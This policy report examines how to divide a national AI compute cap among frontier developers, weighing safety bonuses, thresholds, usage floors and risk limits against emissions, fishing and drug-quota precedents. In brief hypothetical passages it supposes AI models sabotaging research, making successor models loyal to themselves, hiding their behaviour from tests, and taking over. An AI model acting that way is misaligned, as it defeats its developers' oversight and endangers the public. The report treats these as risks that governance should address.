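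A score based on how much a developer spends on safety would be especially easy to game, because the developer could raise it by relabeling existing work as safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that regulators struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and that real safety research can also improve capabilities.

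Each rule also gives officials some power over individual developers. The AI Futures Project notes that a government cannot punish a company it dislikes with compute limits that apply equally to all companies. The group would still prefer risk limits enforced by outside assessors if they could be done well, but admits they are easier to abuse because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes a similar point about chips that could enforce rules by themselves. If the same rules apply to every chip, whoever writes them has little arbitrary power over any one owner, while an authority that licenses individual developers has more.

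A pass-fail test of specific, checkable practices comes close to a uniform rule, because officials choose the list and then determine whether each developer has done what is on it. A weighted rule requires them to decide how much a year of good incident reporting should count compared with better security. The Federal Communications Commission had to make that kind of judgment when it compared the merits of rival applicants for broadcast licenses.

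On the other hand, one biased decision does more damage under a threshold. If an official takes 3 points off Alder's score, Alder fails and loses 62.5 units, whereas under the weighted rule it would lose 1.1. But Alder would surely appeal the failure, and it might never notice the smaller loss.

### Effects on rivals

A weighted rule gives more compute to safer developers, but that does not always make the race between them safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a related case, in which a government can make compute cheaper for one of the competing developers. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning the race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that ruins the prize for everyone.

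They found that helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rival usually reduces the overall danger, while helping one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often increases it. The rival takes less care in order to keep up, and the favored developer may not become careful enough to make up for that. A very large subsidy avoids this problem because the rival can no longer compete, so the favored developer can concentrate on safety.

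This is worrying for a scheme of modest bonuses, but not conclusive. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by running the model with many sets of numbers, but did not prove them. Their result about much more careful developers also assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and it fails if any developer can. They define a "safety-conscious" developer as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve, and other definitions give different answers. Their model also doesn't include a safety score. Under a weighted rule, a rival that cut corners on safety would lose compute if its score reflected this.

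The weighted rule also discourages developers from sharing safety research. Suppose Birch publishes a technique that raises both rivals' weights by 0.1. The weighted claims become 55, 36 and 18, and Birch's share falls from 35.3 to 33.0 units. To keep its original share, Birch would need enough credit to raise its own weight from 1.2 to about 1.33. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the safety research they do with a required amount of compute, partly so that they cannot profit from passing off capability research as safety work. Under a weighted rule, Birch would lose compute by publishing such research if it raised its rivals' weights.

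A threshold rule avoids this problem when all the rivals already pass, because Birch can then help them without losing anything. But if Birch's technique helps Cedar pass, Birch's share falls from 37.5 to 30 units, a loss more than three times as large as under the weighted rule. A developer would therefore be most reluctant to help the rival that most needs it.

### The company factor in *AI Cap-and-Trade*

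Bornstein and Bedi's formula for allowances to run AI models adjusts each company's allowance by an "assistance factor", which could include a safety weight. A government can lower the factor for companies that break the rules, or raise it above 1 to reward clean energy or to discourage a company from moving to a country with weaker rules.

In the formula, output times an efficiency benchmark serves as the base claim, and the factor serves as the weight. With claims of 50, 30 and 20 and factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, the formula awards 50, 36 and 16 units. These total 102, which is 2 more than the allowance. If the allocator divides each award by 1.02 to fit the cap, it gets the weighted shares of 49.0, 35.3 and 15.7.

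Without the final scaling step, Birch would receive 36 units regardless of its rivals' factors, so sharing its research would not reduce its award. The weighted rule discourages sharing only because it scales awards to fit a fixed total. An allocator can avoid this by setting awards low enough to fit under the cap even if every developer earned the highest factor.

### A pass mark with a small bonus

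A mixed design could use a threshold to keep out dangerous developers and a bonus to encourage the rest to do better. Bornstein and colleagues propose a version in which the regulator rejects every model below the standard, pairs the others at random, and gives a premium, such as a tax credit, to the developer of the safer model in each pair. In simulations, this raised spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%, compared with a threshold alone. The increase in participation nearly disappeared when the standard was very easy or very hard to meet.

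A small premium achieves little, though. In one version of their model, if reaching the standard costs 0.5 and the premium is worth 0.1 to a developer, the developer spends 0.514, less than 3% above the minimum. A premium of 0.25 raises its spending to 0.587. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure compliance accurately and that more compliance always costs more. To support the second assumption, the researchers trained image classifiers on faces and found that the classifiers became fairer as the data became more balanced. That is weak evidence about whether the same is true of safety at a frontier developer.

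Choosing a winner from each pair also brings back the problem of measurement error. If two developers have true scores of 72 and 73, and the measurement error in each score has a standard deviation of 5, the less safe one wins 44% of the time. Wide bands avoid most of these arbitrary results, since developers with similar scores usually get the same bonus.

Economists have found other reasons to ignore small differences. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) studies two rivals that compete on several fronts and describes cases in which the best way to encourage effort is to split the prize equally unless one has a large enough lead. With five fronts, for example, a 3–2 result might count as a tie and a 4–1 result as a win. Rivals then work both to avoid losing and to turn a tie into a win.

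The number of bands also matters. *Optimal grading contests* (2022) finds that a larger top prize makes everyone work harder, a larger bottom prize makes everyone work less, and a larger middle prize encourages weaker contestants but discourages the strongest. An allocator that mainly wanted to improve the weaker developers could therefore add a middle band. But with only about five frontier developers, several bands might each contain one company, which would be little different from scoring developers individually.

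Suppose a two-band design requires a score of 70 to pass and 85 to earn a 10% bonus. The allocator first divides 90.9 units (100/1.1) among the developers that pass, which leaves enough for all of them to earn the bonus. Alder passes without a bonus and gets 56.8 units. Birch gets 34.1 units plus a bonus of 3.4, or 37.5 in total. The remaining 5.7 units stay in reserve.

If Alder later reaches the upper band, its bonus comes from the reserve and Birch loses nothing, so Birch has no reason to hide its research from Alder. This works only if the allocator leaves unclaimed units unused. If it gave them to developers that had already earned bonuses, Birch would again lose compute when Alder improved.

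Birch is close to the upper line, so it has a 39% chance of wrongly missing its bonus. It would then lose 3.4 units, which is much less serious than a wrongful failure.

Alder still has a 34% chance of missing the pass mark and losing its whole share. The allocator could soften this with a sliding scale, under which a developer that scored 60 would get nothing, one that scored 65 half its normal share, and one that scored 70 all of it. Alder's chance of losing everything would fall below 1%, and it would keep about 89% of its normal share on average. However, a developer with a true score of 65, which should fail, would also keep about half its share. This might be acceptable for a few months while the developer fixed its problems, but not if a problem were as serious as leaving model weights open to theft.

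Only security can currently be scored even roughly, so the simplest practical version would use RAND's security levels. An allocator could require level 3 and give a 10% bonus for level 4. Developers would also have to give evaluators access and report incidents on time, but would earn no bonus for either.

A 10% bonus might be too small. If progress were proportional to compute, the bonus would make up for security measures that slowed a developer's work by up to 9%. But progress probably grows more slowly than compute. Gan's scenario assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, a 10% bonus would make up for a slowdown of less than 5%, and the allocator would have to offer 21% to make up for a 9% slowdown.

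## Could a license dictate what the compute is used for?

A safety bonus gives a developer more compute for meeting conditions on security, testing and incident reporting, but the developer could still put its whole share into building a stronger model as fast as possible. A license could go further and set conditions on what the compute is used for. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems is one example. Other proposals would reserve part of each developer's compute for customers or for safety research.

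### Floors for customers and safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require every frontier developer to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers. At least 25% would go to safety research that the developer publishes or to outside safety nonprofits, leaving at most 5% for improving its own models. The group calls the plan tentative and offers the percentages as examples.

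The plan doesn't depend on a national cap, but its floors could easily be added to one. A developer with 40 units of compute would have to use at least 28 for customers and 10 for safety research, leaving at most 2 for capability research. If the national allowance were 100 units, the whole country would have at most 5 for capability research, however the allocator divided the shares.

The floors would also make a safety bonus less attractive. Birch, the invented developer with strong security, earned a bonus of 3.4 units, but under the floors it could use only 0.17 units to improve its models. The rest could still earn money from customers or support published research, but a company that wants compute mainly to stay ahead of its rivals would have less reason to seek the bonus.

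The customer floor lets companies keep earning while their research slows, but it has loopholes. A company could pay a customer to generate training data with its model and send the data back, or train on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. A 100% floor would amount to a pause, which the group would use only as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep making inference cheaper during it.

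Anthropic, for example, is far from both floors. Gan estimates from the registration statement for Anthropic's stock offering that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. That figure excludes free users. Unless they make up much of the gap, a 70% floor would require Anthropic to more than double the compute it devotes to customers. Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so some of the extra compute would sell, though probably at lower prices.

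Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13–20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes sharing such figures with the public. Gan notes that it rests on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic normally manages its chips as one pool without accounting for each workload. If research took 73% of the company's compute, safety work took about 4% of the total. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a larger share, 20% of the compute it had secured so far, to aligning superintelligence over four years.

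### Why the safety research would have to be public

Cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference, but separating safety research from capability research is much harder. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Developers can use a test that exposes a model's mistakes to decide what to train next. The developer also knows far more than any auditor about why it ran an experiment. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two.

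The proposed solution is to have auditors check whether the company published the work, so that they don't have to judge what the work was for. Suppose an experiment costs 10 and gives the company an advantage worth 15 as long as the method stays secret. The company will run it. If publication lets rivals copy the method and reduces the advantage to 4, the company would lose 6 by running it.

Publishing safety research can make it worse, though. A company learns most from experiments on the systems it runs, but companies don't want to expose their production code and best algorithms to competitors, so they might study older or simpler models instead.

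The AI Futures Project therefore suggests a compromise in which companies would publish all results and most code, with approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would have the full records and make sure companies published any capability gains. The floor would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent it all on capability research, and rise to 25% once the system worked.

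Each exception weakens the deterrent. Rivals gain little from a published result if its code stays secret or if only the largest company has enough chips to apply it. Publication also helps foreign developers. The group would extend publication to all AI research under an international agreement, but would limit it to safety research in a purely American scheme.

Auditors could instead keep the work confidential, check that it was safety research, and estimate how much the company would gain by building the findings into its models. The government would then adjust the floor according to the size of these spillovers. The AI Futures Project considers this a competitive alternative to publication.

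Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give two examples of how a company might divide its compute. Capability research takes 66% without pacing and 20% with it, and customers get 51% with pacing. Dean and Larsen expect companies to be under heavy pressure to evade the limit, but argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the 5% that the August plan leaves for capability research.

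### How much would the floors slow progress?

The AI Futures Project modeled floors that begin when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. It assumed that spillover from safety research would equal another 5% of compute for capability research, making 10% in all. It found that under a constant percentage, most of the added time comes at fairly low capability levels.

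Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a simpler model that shows why. A developer divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and at "full speed" they get 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that outperforms top human experts in virtually all mental work. It rises at a rate of

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *x* is the fraction of compute in capability research, *K* is the developer's total compute, and φ(*F*) is how productive its current AI makes research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that φ rises tenfold, and that the full-speed journey takes 18 months. Because of the square root, a developer that halves *x* still has 71% of its speed at any given level of capability and compute. It finishes only 4.1 months late.

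In his spillover cases, each unit of safety compute speeds capability research as much as 0.2 units of capability compute would. With a 25% floor that comes to 5% of the developer's compute, the same as the AI Futures Project's assumption. Applying Gan's equations to the floors gives these times:

| | Full speed | Floors, with spillover | Floors, no spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to reach *F* = 0.5 | 15.1 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
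| Months to reach *F* = 1 | 18.0 | 28.3 | 33.1 |

With spillover, the floors add about ten months, but more than nine of them come before the halfway point. The second half, when the AI is most dangerous, lengthens only from 2.9 months to 3.7, because the slowed developer has far more compute by the time it gets there.

Under a national cap, if a developer's compute stayed constant, the floors would lengthen every stage, including the last, by the same factor of about 2.3. They would therefore do more good under a tight cap than in a country where compute keeps doubling.

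### The assumed danger

Gan also models the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The monthly hazard is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the risk of each month spent at a given capability, *k* is the risk of each step up in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Slower progress means more months at each level, which increases the total risk from *h* but not from *k*. It also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

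Nobody has measured *h* or *k*. Gan constructs them from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in AI takeover. He assumes that half the risk depends on time and that three-quarters of it falls in the second half of capability. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%.

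By these equations, the two floors with spillover would cut the risk from 75% to about 19%. That number is not a reliable forecast. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same hazard functions would give a full-speed risk of 94%. His comparisons between policies are more reliable, since several stay the same when he starts from a risk of 5% or 90%.

### Who should give up the compute?

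Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from research delays better models and also delays the day when that research ends and its chips can serve customers. Gan finds that if customers could use all those chips, the second delay does enough harm that the compute should come from customers. If customers could use less than about 63.5% of the developer's compute by then, taking it from research does less harm.

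That dividing line varies a lot. When research starts with more than 64% of compute, slowing it causes so little delay that the extra safety compute should come from research, however much customers could use. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from research. This supports the direction of the August plan, at least for a company like Anthropic. The result also depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly extra service loses value to customers.

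Gan also predicts that safety compute should usually fall relative to customer compute as AI advances, because safety knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger. In one test, he limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff. A constant safety share of 14.8% then reduces the risk from 75% to 57.7%. A share that starts above a third and falls to 5% by the halfway point reduces it to 51.0%, with the same loss to customers.

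A flat 25% floor gives up that gain. But the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late, when smarter AI can help with safety research. The disagreement depends on how much AI improves that research. In Gan's model, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive during the takeoff before his advice could reverse.

Regulators would also have to choose the floors before knowing how safety research works. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the technology and rules that keep each share constant. Committing early adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk without spillover, but can add 5.9 points with it, even under the 11.5% limit. Spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator feared, and a regulator who had known this would have required more safety research. Measuring spillover is therefore worth real effort.

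The model covers one developer that obeys perfectly and has no aims of its own. It represents a rival only as a 12-month limit on delay, so it cannot show how competing developers would react to floors.

### Limiting the age of models that do research

The AI Futures Project also suggests replacing the floors with a waiting period. A company could train whatever it liked, but only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist its AI research.

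This age limit would have the most effect when AI is improving fastest. In Gan's full-speed scenario, AI makes research 1.5 times as fast after nine months as at the start, and ten times as fast after 18. A nine-month-old model would be two-thirds as productive as the newest one at month 9, but 15% as productive at month 18. By slowing progress, the age limit would narrow that later gap, but the pattern agrees with the AI Futures Project's own modeling. Compared with the floors, the age limit allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

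The rule would also delay by nine months the first opportunity for a model capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its own goals, to do so. The company would probably release new models to the public before using them for internal research. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much would lose little by agreeing to the rule.

Auditors would have to decide when a model was assisting AI research, which could be difficult when it writes most of a company's code. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful but would open loopholes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. The commenter also doubted that anyone could define the end of training. Developers keep adjusting finished models, and a regulator would have to decide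 which adjustments restarted the nine months.

### A uniform floor or a limit on risk?

A floor treats careful and reckless developers alike. Under the risk limit the AI Futures Project prefers, several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, weighting the assessors the same way for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling.

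The group's example of a risk ceiling is about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.99⁵⁴, or 58%, leaving a 42% risk. That is close to the 40% the group thinks the United States might achieve by acting alone while staying ahead of China. The Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft to one in a billion per flight hour. Per hour, the proposed AI ceiling is almost 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be much worse.

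Under a monthly ceiling, the total risk still grows with time and with the number of developers. Three developers at the ceiling would run a combined risk of 42% over 18 months, or about 60% if the precautions stretched that period to 30 months. A fourth developer would raise the 18-month figure to just over 51%. An allocator that relied on such ceilings would have to ration risk as well as compute, lowering each developer's ceiling as it admitted more developers.

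A risk limit has the advantage of rewarding any precaution that works. If a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, the company should withdraw it, but under the floors it could keep using the model with 5% of its compute. A risk limit would also encourage companies to choose slower but safer designs, pay for close monitoring, and give someone the authority to shut down a misbehaving model. A company with a strong safety case could advance faster.

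All this depends on assessors producing believable numbers. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no quantitative estimates. Monthly assessments could also miss slower dangers, such as rivals stealing a model, and might not reward safety research that takes years to produce results.

Floors are cruder but easier to check, and they leave officials little discretion because every developer must meet the same percentage. The burden can still differ between developers. A company that already serves many customers would change little, while a research company with no product would have to find customers for 70% of its compute or leave those chips idle.

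Some proposals would have the government act only after companies cross a threshold. IFP wants CAISI to work out in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If companies crossed those thresholds, the government would encourage them to shift compute to customers, new applications and safety work. IFP doesn't think automation justifies this yet, and it wants to avoid creating a regulatory system prone to misuse.

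ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a fixed trigger on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The author admits that a 25% floor at 205 would come very late, since the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210.

The AI Futures Project would start now with a trial safety floor of 5–20% and move to risk limits only after building up competent assessors.

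## Have other capped quotas been tied to conduct?

Governments have attached conditions to shares of other capped quantities, though nobody has tried floors, risk ceilings or safety bonuses on a national compute allowance. The European Union withholds some free emission allowances from factories that ignore advice on saving energy. EU fisheries law requires governments to consider the environment when they divide their catch quotas. In the United States, companies must meet security rules to receive any share of the national production total for addictive medicines.

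### Free emission allowances in Europe

The EU's Emissions Trading System caps the greenhouse gases that about 10,000 power stations, factories and other plants may emit. Each allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the total number of allowances shrinks every year. López Hernández (2026), in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that companies normally have to buy allowances. Factories that might otherwise move abroad get some free.

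A factory's free allowances depend on its output and on a benchmark, which is the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of plants making the same thing. If the benchmark is one allowance per tonne, a factory that makes 100,000 tonnes gets 100,000 free allowances. If it emits 120,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it has to buy 20,000 more. Bornstein and Bedi's formula for compute works similarly.

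EU regulators revise a factory's free emissions allowances when its average output over two years moves more than 15% from its historical level. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024) show that adjustments and corrections cut free allowances for 2021–2025 by 4%, from a planned 2,791 million to 2,679 million. Regulators can update thousands of shares every year, and a compute allocator would have far fewer to update.

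The law reserves 57% of all allowances for auction. If the factories' claims add up to more than the remainder, regulators reduce every claim by the same percentage. In 2020 factories received only 78% of the allowances the formula set for them, so a factory with a claim to 100,000 allowances lost almost 22,000 without doing anything wrong. There was no such reduction for 2021–2025, and the law now provides a buffer of 3% of all allowances to help avoid one. The buffer serves the same purpose as the reserve in a compute scheme with safety bonuses.

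### The 20% condition

Until 2023, factories received free allowances whether or not they tried to save energy. A reform that year introduced a penalty, starting with the allowances for 2026–2030. The European Commission's *Guidance on conditionality of free allocation* (2024) explains how it works.

Large companies must have an energy audit at least every four years, or run a certified energy management system. If an audit from 2019–2022 recommended improvements at a factory and the company has not made all of them, the factory loses 20% of its free allowances. An independent verifier checks whether the work is complete, and the national authority relies on that check. The factory can recover the lost allowances by proving in a later yearly report that it has finished the work.

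A factory can ignore a recommendation without losing allowances if:

- the investment would take more than three years to pay for itself
- it would cost more than 5% of the factory's yearly turnover, 25% of its profit, or half the yearly value of the allowances at stake
- the factory has cut emissions by the same amount in another way
- the change would not save energy in the industrial process itself
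- the factory has not yet reached the operating conditions, such as a planned maintenance shutdown, on which the payback estimate depended

The loss is large compared with the work the factory has to do. The average price of an allowance in 2025 was €73, according to *Conditionalities on receiving free allowances in the EU ETS* (2026), a brief that the Dutch consultancy CE Delft wrote for an environmental group. At that price, a factory with 100,000 free allowances would lose €1.46 million a year, or €7.3 million over five years. The factory only has to make improvements that pay for themselves within three years, and any single recommendation that costs more than €730,000, half of one year's loss, is exempt.

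An allocator could set its compute penalties the same way. The hypothetical developer that would lose $477 million from a 10% cut would have to carry out any security measure costing up to about $239 million. But the most expensive measures would be exempt, and those may be the ones that would stop a foreign intelligence service. To require them, an allocator would need a threshold with no exemption for cost.

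A 20% cut is also a useful middle course between a small bonus and total exclusion. Alder, the hypothetical developer that could wrongly fail a safety test, would lose 10 of its 50 units instead of all of them. But Cedar, which deserves to fail, would keep 16 of its 20 units, so a cut of this size suits only less serious failures.

Two details of the European rule would be worth changing. First, a factory that skips one recommendation loses as much as one that skips ten. Second, the rule has another 20% penalty, for the dirtiest plants, but a factory can't receive both, so one that has already failed one condition loses nothing more by failing the other. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have less reason to report incidents on time once it had failed its security inspection.

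Companies also have a new reason to want a mild audit, because a factory whose auditor recommends nothing keeps all its allowances. Under a certified energy management system, the evaluators can be the company's own qualified staff. The relevant audits for 2026–2030 came before the reform became law, which limits the problem until the next audits. AI auditors would face the same pressure from the start of a compute cap, because hardly any earlier audits of frontier developers exist.

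### Plans for the dirtiest plants

The second penalty applies to plants that emit more per tonne of product than 80% of their peers. They lose 20% of their free allowances unless they have an approved plan to become climate-neutral. This penalty applies only if the product accounts for more than a fifth of the plant's free allowances.

This kind of relative standard works better with many plants than with a handful of AI developers. With five companies, one is always in the worst fifth, even if all five are careful.

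CE Delft notes that it is hard to judge whether a company's plan for cutting emissions is credible or whether the company is making progress, especially across industries that use different technology. A benchmark is easier to verify, although it may encourage cheap, quick improvements over deeper changes. An AI developer's plan for making its future models safe would be at least as hard to assess as a steel company's plan for switching to hydrogen.

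The reform also lets district heating plants receive an extra 30% of free allocation from 2026 to 2030 if they invest at least the value of the extra allowances in cutting emissions. A similar rule for compute would let a developer earn extra units by spending the value of those units on safety, but officials would have to decide which spending counted.

### Has the condition cut emissions?

It is too early to judge the new rule because factories have only begun to receive allowances under it. No official count of factories that lost a fifth of their allowances appears to be public. Evidence from before the reform shows what happened when companies received a valuable share with no conditions.

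*Conditionalities, Earmarking, Frontloading* (Nguyen and Moscovici, 2026), a Jacques Delors Institute paper, reports that emissions from the plants in the system fell by about half between 2008 and 2025. Power stations accounted for nearly three-quarters of the decline, while industrial emissions fell by only 21%. Most power stations have had to buy their allowances since 2013, but governments also spent heavily on wind and solar power, so industry's free allowances only partly explain its slower progress.

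Between 2008 and 2019, companies in fifteen industries, including steel and cement, received more free allowances than they needed to cover their emissions. Nguyen and Moscovici cite an estimate that this gave them windfall profits of €26–46 billion. If an AI developer could resell compute, an overly generous base claim would give it a similar windfall, and taking away a fifth of the claim might still leave it with more than it needed.

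Nguyen and Moscovici expect conditions to help only "at the margin". Companies respond to profit, and some of the changes that would matter most are not yet profitable. CE Delft cites an estimate that making steel with hydrogen costs €128–256 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while an allowance costs €73. A steelmaker that switched would lose at least €55 for each tonne avoided, and the threat of losing allowances for skipping an energy-saving measure does not change that.

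The equivalent in AI would be a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve, such as reliably testing whether a model is hiding its behavior. Cutting a developer's compute can push it to keep better logs or restrict access to its model weights, but cannot produce such a test.

The UK ETS Authority considered conditions for Britain's own emissions trading system but decided against them, citing the administrative burden and the limited effect on emissions. The first objection is weaker for compute, since inspecting about five frontier developers is much less work than inspecting hundreds of factories. The second objection depends on whether the conditions cover practices that developers would otherwise neglect.

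### Paying the last fifth afterwards

In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July, the European Commission acknowledged that free emissions allowances had not driven major changes in industries such as steel, cement and chemicals. It proposed stricter conditions from 2031, requiring every factory to submit a plan to invest in cutting emissions within the EU. A verifier would check the plan, and the national authority would have to approve it. The factory would receive 80% of its free allowances year by year, and the other 20% only at the end of the five-year period, after a verifier confirmed that the investments and a significant cut in emissions had happened.

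The factory with 100,000 free allowances a year would instead receive 80,000 each year and a final allocation of 100,000, worth €7.3 million at the 2025 price. The burden of proof would also change, because the factory would have to earn that final allocation rather than defend allowances it already expects to receive.

A compute allocator could hold back part of each share in the same way, but five years would be too long. A factory can save an allowance and use or sell it later, while chips soon go out of date. A developer would therefore value units promised for 2036 much less than units it could use now. Holding back a fifth of the year's compute until a midyear inspection would make more sense, as long as the inspection happened on time.

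The proposal would also require a company that moved the relevant production out of the EU to return the allowances it received because of its plan. The allocator could not take back compute that a developer had already used, so it would need another penalty, such as a fee equal to the compute's value.

Environmental groups think the conditions are too easy. The EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* says companies could keep receiving an effective subsidy without making meaningful investments. CE Delft suggests a stricter rule requiring companies to invest the full value of their free allowances. The factory in the example would then have to spend €7.3 million every year, and ordinary maintenance or a more efficient gas boiler generally wouldn't count.

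The proposal would pair the new conditions with more generous allocations. Dwyer (2026), in *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*, reports that companies would receive free allowances for longer than planned. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, calculate that the volume and value of free allowances would rise significantly. They also warn that emissions in 2040 could be twice that year's cap if surplus allowances from earlier years and the extra ones in the proposal gradually reach the market.

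That warning matters for compute because Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances. If developers saved units for several years and then used them all in one year, the country could far exceed that year's allowance. A treaty partner would probably object, so the allocator might have to let unused units expire.

Governments have fought much harder over the benchmarks than over the 20% penalty. When the Commission updated the benchmarks in 2026, several countries asked it to freeze them. The final version gave industry about €4 billion more in free allowances, and 17 of the 27 member states voted for it. Even so, free allocation was due to fall by more than 16% on average from its 2021 level. AI developers would likewise have more to gain from lobbying over their base claims than over a safety penalty, because the claims determine most of their allocation.

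### Fishing quotas

EU fisheries ministers set yearly catch limits for most commercial fish stocks, and each country receives a fixed percentage of each limit to divide among its own boats. This is the closest match to a national compute allowance under a treaty, since an international agreement sets the total and the national government allocates it.

Article 17 of Regulation 1380/2013, the EU's main fisheries law, requires governments to use transparent and objective criteria, including environmental, social and economic ones, when they allocate fishing quotas. These may include the environmental impact of fishing, a boat's record of obeying the rules, its contribution to the local economy and its past catches. Governments must also try to provide incentives for selective or low-impact fishing gear.

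The article assigns no weights to these criteria and sets no penalty for boats that do badly on them. Past catches are on the same list as environmental impact, so a government can follow the wording and still divide its quota much as it did before. Most countries have continued to rely mainly on past catches. While it was a member, Britain kept basing most of its allocations on landings from 1994 to 1996. In 2016 the High Court in London rejected a challenge from Greenpeace, which argued that the British system gave too little weight to the environment.

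Some countries reward cleaner fishing with part of their quota. Denmark has a scheme that gives extra quota to small coastal boats, with an advantage for those using low-impact gear. Such schemes can change little, because the main quota is still divided by past catches. Suppose two boats share a quota of 100 tonnes, and their past catches entitle them to 60 and 40. The government sets aside 5 tonnes for low-impact fishing, and only the smaller boat qualifies. It gets 38 tonnes from the main quota and 5 from the reserve, or 43 in total, which is 3 more than it would have had without the scheme.

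A law that told a compute allocator to "take safety into account" would probably have the same result, because officials would find last year's usage figures easier to defend than a judgment about safety, and the largest developers would insist on those figures. To avoid this, the law would have to state how much of the allowance depended on safety.

Relying on past use also encourages developers to inflate their use before a scheme begins. If a government announced that it would divide compute according to use in 2027, developers would buy and run as many chips as possible that year, including chips they had no good use for. Basing shares on a period that has already ended avoids this.

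In fishing, equipment is easier to inspect than behavior. An inspector in port can measure a net, but cannot easily tell how the crew used it at sea or what they threw overboard. Inspectors would have the same difficulty detecting whether an AI developer loosened its security controls after an inspection.

### Production quotas for controlled drugs

The United States limits how much of certain addictive drugs companies may make. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a yearly production total for each drug in Schedules I and II, the two most restricted categories. These drugs include opioids such as oxycodone and stimulants such as Adderall. The DEA bases each total on estimates of medical, scientific and export needs and of necessary reserve stocks. It then gives each manufacturer a quota.

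Only registered companies can receive a quota, and they must store the drugs securely, keep detailed records and allow inspections. The DEA can refuse or revoke a registration, and it can suspend one immediately if public health or safety is in imminent danger. Registration is therefore a threshold requirement, and the size of a quota depends mainly on factors such as sales, stocks and expected demand.

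A 2018 law linked the quotas to diversion, the movement of drugs into illegal use. For five opioids, including fentanyl and oxycodone, the DEA must estimate how much was diverted and reduce the quotas accordingly. It reduces the national total, which spreads the cut across the industry. If 100 kilograms of a drug are diverted from a manufacturer that makes 30% of the supply, and each company's quota is cut in proportion to its output, that manufacturer loses 30 kilograms and its competitors together lose 70.

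Cutting the whole industry's quota gives any one company only a weak incentive to prevent leaks. It can still be the right response when nobody knows where the leak was, or when the whole industry is producing too much. An allocator might cut the national compute allowance after an AI incident for the same reasons, but it would also need to penalize the developer responsible.

Critics blame the quotas for shortages. In October 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a shortage of Adderall, and patients struggled to fill prescriptions for a long time afterwards. The DEA and the FDA replied in August 2023 that makers of amphetamine medicines had sold only about 70% of their 2022 quota and could have made a billion more doses.

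Both sides may be partly right. The national total was large enough, but a manufacturer that runs short cannot buy a rival's unused quota. It has to ask the DEA for more, and the DEA has been slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2015 that the DEA had missed its deadlines for setting quotas every year from 2001 to 2014. In 2024 the DEA raised the limit for lisdexamfetamine, another stimulant, by about 24%.

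A compute allocator that banned resale would face the same problem. One developer might leave chips idle because it had lost customers or was waiting for a power connection, while another needed more compute. The allocator could reclaim unused units every few months and reassign them, as long as it could decide faster than the DEA has.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog by a psychiatrist, favorably compares drug controls with Plan A's rules for AI chips. Both require factories and buyers to register, accept inspections and protect what they hold. The psychiatrist says drug controls do not raise prices much, citing Xanax at $14 for a month's supply. But he finds them extremely burdensome in another way, because doctors fill out more forms, patients miss prescriptions and there are "occasional crippling shortages".

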